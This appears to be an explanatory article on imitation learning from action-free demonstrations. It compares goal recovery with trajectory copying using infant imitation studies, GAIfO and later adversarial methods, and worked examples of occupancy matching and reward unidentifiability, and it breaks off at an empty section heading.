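# Does Imitation from Video Without Actions Recover Goals or Only Trajectories?

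## Copying a motion and pursuing its goal

Imitation from observation is a branch of machine learning in which a robot or program (the learner) learns to act from recordings of a person, animal or other machine (the demonstrator). The recordings show where the demonstrator was at each moment, and sometimes what the surroundings looked like, but not the muscle forces, motor currents or key presses that produced the movement. The learner may learn the demonstrator's purpose or only its movements, and in ordinary use it is hard to tell which.

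Suppose two robots learn from a video of a person walking around the left side of a wall to a door. Both then go left and reach the door, so an observer cannot tell them apart. When a crate blocks the left side, one robot walks up to it and stays there because it learned only positions along that side. The other turns back and reaches the door by going around the right side, which nobody in the video did.

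The robot at the crate shows trajectory copying, which means that it reproduces the recorded states, or the transitions between them, even when this no longer achieves the demonstrator's goal. The robot at the door shows goal recovery, which means that it has learned a reward or target that still leads to the demonstrator's outcome when the route, the body or the view differs from the recording. Both terms describe only behaviour, so they can apply whether or not a machine understands anything.

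Copying the exact motion is sometimes correct. If the person was demonstrating a patrol route, the imitator should also pass the wall on the left. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) observe that some tasks require the precise trajectory, while in others it is valid to reach a similar result by a different path. A video of someone walking to a door isn't labeled as one kind of task or the other.

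### States, actions and rewards

Researchers describe such situations with terms from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward. The state, s, is the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the robot and the crate. The action, a, is what the agent does in that state. A policy, π(a|s), fully describes the agent's behavior by giving the probability of each action in each state. The dynamics, T(s′|s, a), give the probability that taking action a in state s leads to the next state s′. Walls, friction, motor strength and the crate are all part of the dynamics.

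The reward, r, is a number that the agent receives at each step and that represents what it should achieve. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives after t steps by γᵗ. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the door and 0 otherwise, the left route takes six steps and the right route eight, and γ is 0.9. Going left is then worth 0.9⁶, about 0.53, and going right is worth 0.9⁸, about 0.43, so an agent with this reward goes left. With the crate in place, the left route is worth 0, and the same agent goes right with its reward unchanged.

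One further quantity recurs in nearly every method. The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted:

μ^π(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s)

Here P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the occupancies add up to one. The transition occupancy, μ^π(s, s′), is the same quantity for pairs of successive states. A superscript E marks the demonstrator's version, μ^E. In the example, if the person walks to the door and stays there, the door has about 53% of the occupancy. If the recording stops on arrival and we rescale the weights to add up to one, the door's share falls to about 10%. The outcome's share of the data therefore depends on when the recording stops. The right side of the wall has an occupancy of zero in both cases.

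Imitation learning means acquiring a policy from a demonstrator's behaviour without being given a reward. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in a given state. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the behaviour, then trains a policy on that reward. The inference is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the difference between the two approaches as asking how an expert acts versus asking why. They expect the second to generalise better when the dynamics or the task have changed, since an agent can work out a new policy from a reward that still holds.

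### Why the actions are missing

Behaviour cloning needs data on the demonstrator's actions, which most recordings lack. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a person teaching a robot by guiding its arm by hand. The robot can log its joint angles, which are part of the state, and its joint torques, which are the actions. This requires the robot, the person and the sensors to be in the same place. A video of someone opening a jar shows the hands and the lid but contains no measurement of the force in the wrist, so it is called an action-free demonstration.

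Cost is one reason to learn from recordings without actions. The other is that actions are often useless to a different body, while positions and outcomes are easier to share. Standard imitation learning from states and actions assumes that demonstrator and learner have the same actions, with the same effects. As Burnwal and colleagues point out, a robot with a low top speed cannot learn to mimic a fast one this way, because it either lacks the fast robot's commands or responds to them differently. Even two robots of the same make begin to respond differently to the same commands as batteries run down, parts wear or the floor changes.

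Even if the recording leaves out the actions, the slow robot still cannot be where the fast one was at each moment. Which parts of the recording it should keep depends on what the recorded motion was for.

### Infants who saw an adult fail

Developmental psychologists had to separate the same two outcomes in children too young to explain themselves. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) showed 18-month-olds an adult trying and failing to do something with each of five objects the children could not have seen before. One was a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard. The adult pulled on both ends three times, and each time a hand slipped off. The adult did not express failure in words or facial expressions. In another task, the adult aimed a stick at a button and missed each time.

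Forty children took part, in four groups of ten, and each child had 20 seconds with each object. Children who had seen the adult try and fail performed the intended act in 40 of 50 trials (80%), and those who had seen the adult succeed performed it in 38 of 50 (76%). The rate was 24% for children who had seen no demonstration and 20% for those who had seen the adult handle the objects in an unrelated way. A child who copied the visible motion of the failed attempt would have let a hand slip off the dumbbell.

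The children were able to copy motions. In the group that saw unrelated handling, nine of ten children reproduced at least one of these arbitrary movements, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards. They seem to have copied the movements because they saw no goal to pursue. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?* reviews later work that also suggests young children mostly imitate the means when the set-up makes the goal less clear.

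A second experiment, with 60 children and only the dumbbell, replaced the adult's hands with a mechanical device whose pincers made the same pull and slipped off in the same way. Of the children who watched a person, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the machine. Both groups had watched attentively. Meltzoff concluded that children of this age interpret people, but not objects, in terms of goals. The dumbbell's path was nearly the same in both displays, so the children must have responded to more than the path. A machine learning program that received only the path would not have that additional information.

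Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) questioned whether the children read an intention. In *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, they repeated the procedure with forty 19-month-olds and added a group that saw each object before and after the act, while a screen hid the act. These children saw no attempt to interpret, but they still produced the target act in 48% of trials, compared with 54% after failed attempts, 76% after full demonstrations and 25% after unrelated handling. With ten children per group, the 48% rate did not differ reliably from any of the others. When the experimenters counted only the first thing each child did with an object, the rate after failed attempts dropped to 32%, and only the rate after full demonstrations was clearly higher, at 60%. This fits poorly with Meltzoff's impression that the children went straight to the intended act. Some children may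 have found out from the objects what could be done with them, and the failed attempts may have helped by bringing the right parts close together.

### The lamp and the blanket

Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2001), in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds*, asked when infants copy an odd way of doing something. An adult leaned forward and switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. In one condition, she had a blanket loosely round her shoulders and her hands were free. In the other, she pretended to be freezing and held the blanket tightly around herself with both hands. The infants came back a week later and were given the lamp for 20 seconds.

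The conference paper reports that 75% of infants used their heads after seeing the adult's hands free and 27% after seeing them occupied. The commonly used figures come from the 2002 journal version. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) gives them as 69% and 21%, or nine of 13 infants and three of 14. Gergely and colleagues proposed that infants assume the adult acts rationally. On this account, using her head when her hands are free must have some advantage, but when her hands are occupied she has no choice, so an infant with free hands has no reason to copy her. Forgetting does not explain the low figure, since about half of the infants who did not copy pointed at the adult, often laughing.

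Later researchers have proposed simpler explanations. In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) suspected that the strange sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket drew infants' attention away from the head movement. They first reproduced the original contrast, with 10 of 14 infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. They then let another group get used to the wrapped-up adult during five minutes of play. In this group 11 of 15 copied the head touch, although her hands were still occupied and the infants had more time to notice this. The rational account predicts a low number. In the reverse manipulation, the adult's hands were free but two red smiley faces on the table served as a distraction, and 8 of 15 infants copied the head touch, which was not reliably different from either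 original condition.

In 2011, Paulus and colleagues proposed another explanation: infants steady themselves with their hands on the table when they lean forward, so their posture matches that of the free-handed adult but not the wrapped-up one. Beisert and colleagues answer that posture cannot account for the behavior of infants who had got used to the blanket. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, argue that the results of Paulus and colleagues have other explanations.

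Studies do not always find this contrast. *Beyond Rational Imitation* lists four that replicated it, with 12- and 14-month-olds and in several tasks. Heimann and colleagues did not find it in 63 children. The head touch was copied by 12 of the 26 who saw the adult's hands uncovered and 17 of the 37 who saw them covered. Their adult did not shiver or say that she was cold, so the children may not have understood why she had a blanket. The children were also tested after minutes instead of a week.

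The dispute is about why some infants also copied the adult's unusual method, not about whether they reproduced the outcome. In the studies by Gergely and by Beisert, every infant touched the lamp by hand, and most of those who copied the head touch in the original study had already switched the lamp on by hand. Selective copying can come from attention or posture as well as from reasoning about goals, so leaving out part of a demonstration is weak evidence that a learner has worked out the purpose.

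### Four tests for a learner

With machines one can change the situation more freely than with infants, and four changes are particularly useful.

One test is to **block the recorded route**, as the crate in the passage does. A fair version keeps the reward that the learner acquired and lets it practise again in the changed surroundings. Otherwise a robot with the right goal might fail because it has never walked on the right-hand side. Researchers have run such a comparison in a maze with moved walls. Another version of the test removes an obstacle. Gergely and colleagues describe earlier studies in which infants watched a small circle jump over a block to reach a larger circle. When the block was gone, 9- and 12-month-olds looked longer at the now pointless jump than at a straight approach, as if the jump surprised them.

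One way to distinguish copying a motion from pursuing its goal is to give the learner a shorter arm or a heavier load than the demonstrator had. If a robot with a shorter arm follows the recorded shoulder and elbow movements, its hand may close before it reaches the cup. A learner with the demonstrator's goal adjusts the movement until it has the cup.

One test changes the viewpoint: the demonstration is recorded from the corner of a room, while the learner sees through a camera on its own head. The images differ even when the behaviour is identical, so a learner can't match the behaviour by comparing images directly. Success on this test alone doesn't show that the learner has recovered the goal, because it could translate perfectly between the two views and still follow the recorded path into a crate. The test therefore needs to block the recorded route as well as change the viewpoint.

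**A failed or clumsy demonstration** can help show whether a robot is copying a motion or pursuing its goal. If a person reaches for a door handle three times and slips off, a robot that copies the motion will slip too, while one that has recovered the goal will open the door. Most imitation methods aim to match the demonstrator, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis warn that the learner can pick up an expert's errors along with the skill. The objection of Huang and colleagues also applies here, because a robot that already tends to open doors will pass without having inferred anything. The test therefore needs a control in which the same robot sees no attempt. It also needs someone who knows what the demonstrator was trying to do, which is easy to arrange in a laboratory but much harder with recordings of people going about their lives.

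The usual evaluation changes none of these things. It puts the learner back among the same walls, with the same body and the same kind of input, after a competent demonstration, and compares its score with the demonstrator's. For any reward that depends on the states an agent passes through, the expected total is

(1 / (1 − γ)) · Σ μ^π(s, s′) · r(s, s′)

with the sum taken over all pairs of successive states. If the learner's transition occupancy equals the demonstrator's, this total is the same for both of them whatever r is. It is the same for a reward that pays for reaching the door, for one that pays for keeping to the left and for one that pays for staying close to the wall. A perfect score confirms the match and gives no information about which of these rewards, if any, the learner has acquired. To find out, an evaluator has to measure the robot again with the crate in the passage,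 and count only whether it gets to the door.

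## How adversarial imitation works without action labels

Adversarial imitation is the best-known way to match a demonstrator's transition occupancy. It trains two neural networks, the learner's policy and a discriminator, against each other. The discriminator takes a sample of behaviour and outputs D, the probability that the sample came from the demonstrator. The learner's reward rises with D, so the policy improves by producing behaviour that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the recording.

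### From state-action pairs to transitions

The method began with recordings that did include actions. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, started from a practical complaint about inverse reinforcement learning. Many of its algorithms solve a whole reinforcement learning problem every time they revise their estimate of the reward, and the reward that comes out at the end does not tell a robot how to act. Ho and Ermon worked out which policy this two-stage procedure produces. They proved that, if nothing restricts the form of the reward, the resulting policy has the demonstrator's occupancy of state-action pairs:

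μ^π(s, a) = μ^π(s) · π(a|s) = μ^E(s, a)

In the proof, the reward assigns a value to each state-action pair, and the algorithm raises or lowers these values until the two occupancies agree. If agreement is the only goal, an algorithm can pursue it directly without recovering the reward function, as generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) does. For this reason, the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully count GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning.

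Only one policy has a given state-action occupancy, because dividing μ(s, a) by μ(s) gives back π(a|s). A learner that matched the demonstrator's occupancy exactly would therefore copy its choices in every state the demonstrator visits. Ho and Ermon considered exact matching useless in practice because a finite recording omits most state-action pairs in a large environment, and an exact match would prevent the learner from ever visiting them. GAIL instead reduces the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the learner's and demonstrator's occupancies, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. In tests on nine simulated control tasks, GAIL nearly always beat its competitors on the harder ones. On a simulated humanoid, it equalled the demonstrator with every amount of data tried, while behaviour cloning reached at most 60% of the demonstrator's performance.

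Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, took the actions out. They argued that an imitator should have the same effect on its surroundings as the demonstrator, whatever commands it uses to get there, so the reward should depend on the step from one state to the next. Their method, GAIfO, compares transition occupancies:

μ^π(s, s′) = μ^π(s) · Σₐ π(a|s) · T(s′|s, a)

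The sum runs over all actions that could carry the agent from s to s′, so two policies that use different actions can have the same transition occupancy. Torabi and colleagues accept this ambiguity because they care about the agent's effect on the environment.

The policy and the discriminator then pull one quantity in opposite directions:

min over π, max over D: E_E[log D(s, s′)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, s′))]

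E_E is the average over the demonstrator's transitions and E_π the average over the learner's. The discriminator raises the total by giving high values to recorded transitions and low values to the learner's, and the policy lowers it by making the two hard to separate. For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator is

D(s, s′) = μ^E(s, s′) / (μ^E(s, s′) + μ^π(s, s′))

With this discriminator in place, the total equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two transition occupancies, less a constant. *Mimicking Better by Matching the Approximate Action Distribution* (2023) defines GAIfO's policy in just these terms, as the one that minimises this divergence. (In the two original papers D runs the other way, with the demonstrator near 0, which swaps D and 1 − D throughout and changes nothing else.)

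Training goes through these steps:

1. Start with random weights for the policy and the discriminator, and cut the recording into pairs of successive states.
2. Run the current policy in the environment and store the transitions it produces.
3. Adjust the discriminator so that D moves towards 1 on the recorded transitions and towards 0 on the learner's.
4. Give each of the learner's transitions the reward r = −log(1 − D(s, s′)).
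5. Adjust the policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the policy no longer improves.

The fifth step makes up for the missing action labels. The learner knows its own actions, and by trial and error it can find one that produces the recorded transition. This takes a lot of practice. Ho and Ermon found that GAIL needed few demonstrations but about as much interaction with the environment as it had taken to train the demonstrator from the true reward.

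### One round with three transitions

Suppose every step on the way to the door is one of three kinds. For each kind, the table gives its share of the occupancy for the demonstrator and for a half-trained learner, the best discriminator's output, and the resulting reward.

| Transition | Demonstrator | Learner | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward along the wall | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
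| Pause on the spot | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Turn the corner towards the door | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

For the first row, D is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and the reward is −log(0.25) = 1.39, using natural logarithms. Stepping forward now earns a much higher reward than pausing, so the policy update makes the learner step forward more often. If its shares become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the Jensen-Shannon divergence falls from 0.25 to 0.07. A new discriminator then gives 0.60, 0.25 and 0.50, and the rewards become 0.92, 0.29 and 0.69. The gap between the rewards for stepping and pausing has narrowed because the learner now matches the demonstrations more closely.

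These rewards measure how far the learner falls short of the recorded frequency, not how useful a step is for getting to the door. Turning the corner is indispensable, but in the first round it earns half as much reward as stepping forward because the learner already does it often enough. The reward is also valid only near the current policy. A learner that treated the first round's rewards as fixed and maximised them would only step forward, overshooting the demonstrator's 60%. Torabi and colleagues update the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much a policy can change at once.

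When all three shares agree, D is 0.5 everywhere and every transition earns the same reward, 0.69. Whether a trained discriminator still encodes a usable goal at that point is a separate question. If the learner tries a step along the right side of the wall, which also leads to the door, D is 0 because the demonstrator's share there is zero, and the reward is −log(1) = 0, the lowest possible value.

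In practice, the rewards are less exact than those in the table because, as Burnwal and colleagues note, training alternates small updates of the two networks instead of optimizing the discriminator fully in each round.

### Why matching states alone is weaker

A simpler discriminator would take one state at a time as input. *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations* (2019) develops this version from the factorisation μ(s, a) = μ(s) · π(a|s), and proposes comparing only the state distribution μ(s) with the demonstrations. The agent's choices of action, π(a|s), then have no direct influence on the discriminator D.

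Burnwal and colleagues illustrate the danger with a demonstrator that moves clockwise around a circle and a learner that moves anticlockwise. If the circle has four markers, at north, east, south and west, and each agent starts at a random marker and advances one marker per step, both agents spend 25% of their time at each marker. A discriminator given only the position outputs 0.5 everywhere, and training stops with the learner still moving anticlockwise. But the two agents share no transitions. The step from north to east makes up 25% of the demonstrator's transitions and none of the learner's, so a discriminator given pairs of consecutive positions separates the two agents perfectly.

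Whether the difference matters depends on the task. A guard who has to be at each corner a quarter of the time can walk in either direction, but direction matters for a runner who could meet oncoming traffic on a track. The definition of the state also matters, because a single state reveals the direction if it includes velocity. Torabi and colleagues were thinking of cyclic tasks such as walking when they warned that the distribution of states may not represent the demonstrator's policy.

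State matching is still used. It makes sense when a learner built differently from the demonstrator cannot reproduce individual transitions, and it can also be a deliberate design choice. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies from the trajectories of an existing policy, uses a discriminator that receives joint positions from a single frame in its main experiments. The discriminator therefore compares how often joint positions occur, not their order.

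### Equal transitions give equal return

The guarantee that equal transition occupancies give equal expected totals follows in a few lines. Write J(π), the return, for a policy's expected total of discounted rewards. If the reward depends only on the current state and the next one, then

J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ · Σ P(sₜ = s, sₜ₊₁ = s′) · r(s, s′)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of states. The reward for a pair is the same at every time step, so one can change the order of the sums and collect everything that depends on time:

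J(π) = Σ r(s, s′) · [Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, sₜ₊₁ = s′)]

The expression in square brackets is the transition occupancy divided by (1 − γ). Subtracting the learner's return from the demonstrator's gives

J(π^E) − J(π) = (1 / (1 − γ)) · Σ [μ^E(s, s′) − μ^π(s, s′)] · r(s, s′)

If the two occupancies are equal, every term in the sum is zero for any r, including the true reward, which was never specified or shown to the learner. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) states the corresponding result for state-action pairs, where a perfect match eliminates the gap between demonstrator and learner regardless of the unknown reward. Torabi and colleagues use the step from returns to occupancies to derive GAIfO.

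So a learner can achieve the demonstrator's goal without representing it. It doesn't need the demonstrator's actions or motors, as long as it can produce the same transitions in the same proportions.

The environment has to stay the same because the transition occupancy depends on the dynamics T. If the crate were on the left side, the demonstrator would take the other route, but the learner's trained policy would not without further training. The equation would still be true, but the occupancies in it would be different, and training did not make them match.

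### Where the guarantee weakens

In practice, learners match the demonstrator's occupancy only approximately. For rewards between 0 and 1, the formula limits the difference in return to half the sum of the absolute differences in occupancy, divided by (1 − γ). In the first round of the three-transition example, the occupancy differences are 0.4, 0.4 and 0, so with γ = 0.9 the returns can differ by at most 4, out of a possible 10. They differ by that much if only forward steps earn a reward of 1, since the demonstrator's return is then 6 and the learner's is 2. If only turning the corner earns a reward of 1, both returns are 3. The loss in return therefore depends on whether the mismatch falls on transitions that the true reward depends on, which one cannot check without knowing that reward.

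A small mismatch can make the learner fail the whole task. Suppose the recording ends as the person turns the door handle, and this last step makes up 1% of the occupancy. A learner that reproduces everything else but stands still for that step matches 99% of the recording and leaves the door shut. If only turning the handle earns a reward, the demonstrator's return is 0.1 and the learner's is 0. The learner has lost the demonstrator's entire return, even though the difference is only 1% of the maximum possible return of 10.

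There is also the matter of how much one can know about the demonstrator's occupancy from a limited number of recordings. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) gives a bound for demonstrations that include actions, in problems with finitely many states. When the learner matches the frequencies it finds in the data, its expected loss of return is at most of the order

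H · √(|S| / N)

where H is the number of steps in an episode, |S| the number of states and N the number of demonstrations. Halving the bound takes four times as many demonstrations. The bound is also essentially tight for this way of matching, so a better proof would not remove the problem.

The result does not cover rewards that depend on the action. For example, a cart might advance one metre with either a gentle push, which carries a penalty of 0.1, or a hard push against its own brake, which carries a penalty of 0.5. The transition is the same in both cases. Over a long run with γ = 0.9, a demonstrator that pushes gently accumulates a discounted penalty of 1, while a learner that pushes against its brake accumulates 5, even though their transition occupancies are equal. According to Burnwal and colleagues, Yang and others identified this in 2019 as the gap between GAIL and GAIfO. When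 both agents have the same dynamics, the difference between their state-action occupancies splits into two parts, the difference between their transition occupancies and the difference between the actions they use to make a given transition. GAIfO reduces only the first part. The second is zero if each transition can be produced by only one action. Otherwise, a learner without action labels may miss a goal such as saving energy.

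The result also does not cover rewards that depend on more than one transition. For example, a robot might always alternate between inspecting two rooms off a corridor, with half of the recordings starting in each room. A learner whose policy depends only on its current position cannot remember which room it last inspected. If it picks a room at random on each visit, its transition occupancy equals the demonstrator's. But after two visits, the demonstrator has always inspected both rooms, while the learner has done so only half of the time.

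### The experiments with GAIfO

Torabi and colleagues tested GAIfO on control tasks from the standard OpenAI Gym collection, simulated in PyBullet. For each task, they first trained a demonstrator with TRPO on the true reward and recorded its behaviour. They then trained learners on varying numbers of the recorded trajectories and averaged the results over ten independent trials. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the demonstrator gets 1.

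In the first set of experiments, the learner received low-dimensional states and was compared with three other methods. Behavioural cloning from observation (BCO) first learns an inverse dynamics model from the learner's own exploration, uses it to guess the demonstrator's actions, and then clones them. Time-contrastive networks reward the learner for being close, in a learned encoding, to where the demonstrator was at the same moment. The third method, GAIL, also received the demonstrator's actions.

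GAIfO came close to GAIL despite having less information, and in most tasks it far outperformed the other two action-free methods, BCO and the time-contrastive method. BCO also did very well at keeping a double pendulum upright, but it did poorly at swinging up a pendulum, hopping and walking. Torabi and colleagues suspect that small early errors carried it away from the states it had learned from. The time-contrastive method did poorly in all four tasks. The researchers attribute this to its requirement that the right state occur at the right moment, which makes little sense for a pendulum that only has to stay up or a gait that repeats itself.

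In the second set, the demonstrations were images. A single image does not show velocity, so the policy received four successive greyscale frames and the discriminator three. GAIfO again beat BCO and the time-contrastive method, but it performed worse than the demonstrator, which had trained on low-level states. It matched an agent that had learned from images with access to the true reward, so the shortfall may come from what images leave out rather than from the lack of a reward. GAIL was not tested here because its discriminator would have needed a major redesign to combine images with actions. The guarantee is also narrower with image inputs, since perfectly matching three-frame sequences ensures equal return only for rewards that can be computed from three frames.

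### Whether GAIfO extracted the goal

Torabi and colleagues write that, on the swing-up task, GAIfO and GAIL have "successfully extracted the goal and learned the task", and they say much the same of GAIfO on the double pendulum. Their evidence in both cases is that the learner performed about as well as the demonstrator.

A learner that matches the demonstrator's return in the environment where the demonstration took place can do the task there, but its score cannot identify the reward the demonstrator was trained on. Torabi and colleagues report no test with a heavier pole, a blocked route or a different body, and none that trains a new policy on the discriminator's reward in a changed environment. Their account of the reward also suggests copying. They expect a task's useful transitions to lie on a thin surface within the space of all transitions, and the reward penalises the learner for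 leaving that surface, which in practice is defined only by the recording.

The tasks make it harder to tell whether the learner recovers the goal or only the trajectory. Once a pendulum is upright, a successful recording consists almost entirely of transitions in which it stays upright, so reproducing them is the same as pursuing the goal. The reward formula may also encourage balancing. Since −log(1 − D) is never negative, a longer episode can only add to the total. If an episode ends when the pendulum or the walking robot falls, as is usual in such tasks, even a useless discriminator that always outputs 0.5 gives a reward of 0.69 for every further step without a fall. Some of the learner's balancing could therefore come from the formula rather than the demonstration. *TAD* credits an earlier adversarial method, DAC, with a study of reward bias. A control with a constant D would show how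 much of the score comes from the formula.

Still, the comparison with time-contrastive networks shows that GAIfO is more flexible than a method that follows the recording moment by moment. A GAIfO learner can start a stride early or late and spread its steps differently over an episode, as long as the overall proportions of its transitions match those in the recording. This falls short of goal recovery because the learner remains tied to the recorded transitions. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of adversarial methods, which may imitate the teacher too closely and force a trajectory that does not suit the current state of the environment.

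### What later adversarial methods changed

Much of the work since GAIfO has focused on making training more efficient and stable. Burnwal and colleagues list methods that reuse old practice data, compare learned encodings instead of raw pixels, reward similarity between individual image patches, or use a diffusion model as the discriminator. These methods make it easier to match the demonstrations, but matching them is still the objective.

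It is also hard to know when to stop adversarial training. In a benchmark, one can save many versions of the policy and keep the one with the highest true reward. Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022) point out in *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* that this is impossible when the true reward is unknown, and that adversarial training lacks a reliable sign of convergence. They replaced the discriminator with explicit models of how likely each transition is, and selected the policy whose transitions came closest to the demonstrator's. This lets users choose a policy without knowing the true reward, but it selects for closeness to the recording and cannot identify a policy that reaches the same outcome by a different route.

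In *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the Jensen-Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum whenever two distributions don't overlap, whether the learner is one step away from the recorded states or a hundred. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to shift the learner's distribution to turn it into the demonstrator's, so it gets smaller as the learner gets closer. Yang and colleagues compute it in an encoding that reflects how states lead to one another, which they train beforehand on a small set of random state sequences. They report expert-level performance in several simulated control tasks from only one or a few action-free episodes. The method reduces the amount of demonstration data the learner needs, and the evaluation is again based on performance on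 the demonstrated task.

Planning gives the reward a larger role. In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, Han, Bao and colleagues (2025) learn a reward adversarially together with an agent that plans with it, and present this as a way to recover the demonstrator's intent. Such an agent keeps comparing courses of action while it operates, so in principle it could turn back at a crate without more training. It would do so only if the learned reward assigned a higher value to the detour than to waiting, and a reward that mainly identifies the recorded transitions would not. Han and colleagues studied generalisation, robustness and efficiency in simulated control and in real-world navigation from one or a few demonstrations.

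*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) addresses demonstrations that the learner physically cannot reproduce. The learner can equal the demonstrator's return only if one of its possible policies can match the demonstrator, and a robot that is too slow has no such policy. The paper's method, EF-GAIfO, trains an additional network to reconstruct transitions from the robot's own experience. If this network reconstructs a recorded transition badly, the robot has probably never done anything like it. Such transitions get a weight near 0 in the discriminator's training, while well-reconstructed ones get a weight near 1. As the robot gains experience, more of the recorded transitions get high weights.

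They measured whether the learner completed the task. In one simulation, a point had to travel eight metres to a goal without exceeding its speed limit, and half of the 20 demonstrations exceeded that limit. GAIfO reached the goal in 15% of trials and EF-GAIfO in 90%. In another simulation, only two of the five demonstrated paths were feasible, and GAIfO succeeded in 50% of trials and EF-GAIfO in 100%. Each of these figures covers 20 training runs with ten trials per run, and the reported spread is consistent with almost every trained policy either always succeeding or always failing. In the third test, a four-legged robot learned in simulation, from 30 human demonstrations, to approach and pick up an object. On the real robot, with ten trials per target setting, EF-GAIfO succeeded in 70 to 80% of trials and GAIfO in 10 to 20%.

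Task success distinguishes learning a goal from learning a trajectory better than similarity to the recording does, and GAIfO's low success rates show how badly plain matching can fail when a match is impossible. The robot could have achieved the higher rates with EF-GAIfO without inferring what the demonstrations have in common. In the point simulations, some of the recordings were feasible and led to the goal, so finding and copying those was enough. In the object task, the policy received the object's position relative to the robot as an input, and the randomly placed objects were all within or near the area that the demonstrations covered. The weights depend on the robot's own motion and not on its surroundings, so a crate on a path that the robot has often walked would not lower the weight of the recorded steps behind the crate. Takebayashi and colleagues leave obstacles and terrain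 to future work.

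## Different goals that fit the same recorded behaviour

Even an endless, error-free recording made in a single environment can fit several rewards. Some would send a learner around a crate, while others would keep it on the recorded side of the wall. Nothing in the recording distinguishes these rewards, so an algorithm that selects one does so because of its designers' assumptions.

### Three rewards for one walk

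The wall and the door can be reduced to a ring of ten cells. The left route from the start, S, to the goal, G, takes four steps, through cells L1, L2 and L3. The right route takes six steps, through R1 to R5. At each step an agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is, and the discount factor is 0.9. The demonstrator goes left and then stays at G.

Reward A gives 1 for each step spent staying at G. Going left earns nothing for four steps and 1 per step after that, for a discounted total of 0.9⁴ / (1 − 0.9) = 6.56. Going right earns 0.9⁶ / (1 − 0.9) = 5.31. Reward B gives 1 for each transition that the demonstrator made, including staying at G. Going left then earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10, the most that any behaviour could earn. Under either reward, the recorded behaviour earns more than any other.

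Suppose a crate blocks the last step of the left route, from L3 to G. Under A, the left side is worth nothing and the learner goes right for 5.31. Under B, going right is also worth 5.31, because it earns nothing until the learner can stay at G, but walking to L3 and then pacing between L3 and L2 is worth more. The walk earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. During the pacing, each step from L2 to L3 repeats a recorded transition and earns 1, and each step back earns 0, which adds 0.9⁴ / (1 − 0.9²) = 3.45. The total is 6.16, so the learner never goes to G.

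A learner with reward B therefore copies the trajectory even if it plans perfectly. More practice with the crate in place would only make it better at pacing.

Reward C is 1 for each step that begins in a cell of the demonstrated route. Walking to G still earns the maximum total of 10, but so does staying at S.

| Behaviour, starting from S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left to G and stay (impossible with the crate) | 6.56 | 10 | 10 |
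| Go right to G and stay | 5.31 | 5.31 | 6.31 |
| Walk to L3, then pace between L3 and L2 | 0 | 6.16 | 10 |
| Stand still at S | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A demonstrator with reward A or B is certain to go straight to G and stay there for ten more steps. One with reward C has no reason to go straight to G, since lingering is just as good. It has two equally good moves at S and three at each of L1, L2 and L3. If it chose evenly among them, it would walk straight to G with a probability of 1/2 · 1/3 · 1/3 · 1/3, or about 2%. It would then stay there for ten more steps with a probability of only 0.1%, because stepping back to L3 would be equally good each time.

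The steady walk to G is therefore strong evidence against C if the demonstrator varies its behaviour when indifferent. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this assumption for optimal demonstrators, and call a policy maximally supportive if it takes every optimal action some of the time. Without the assumption, a demonstrator that goes left out of habit could have reward C, and even a reward of zero everywhere would fit any recording.

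The assumption does not distinguish A from B, and many methods rely on a rule of thumb in such cases. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes a standard one, due to Ng and Russell. It looks for a reward that makes the observed actions much better than the alternatives, with a penalty for large or numerous rewards. The penalty favours A, which rewards one transition, over B, which rewards five. That choice is correct if the demonstrator was walking to a door, but wrong if they were demonstrating a patrol route.

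### Differences that never affect behaviour

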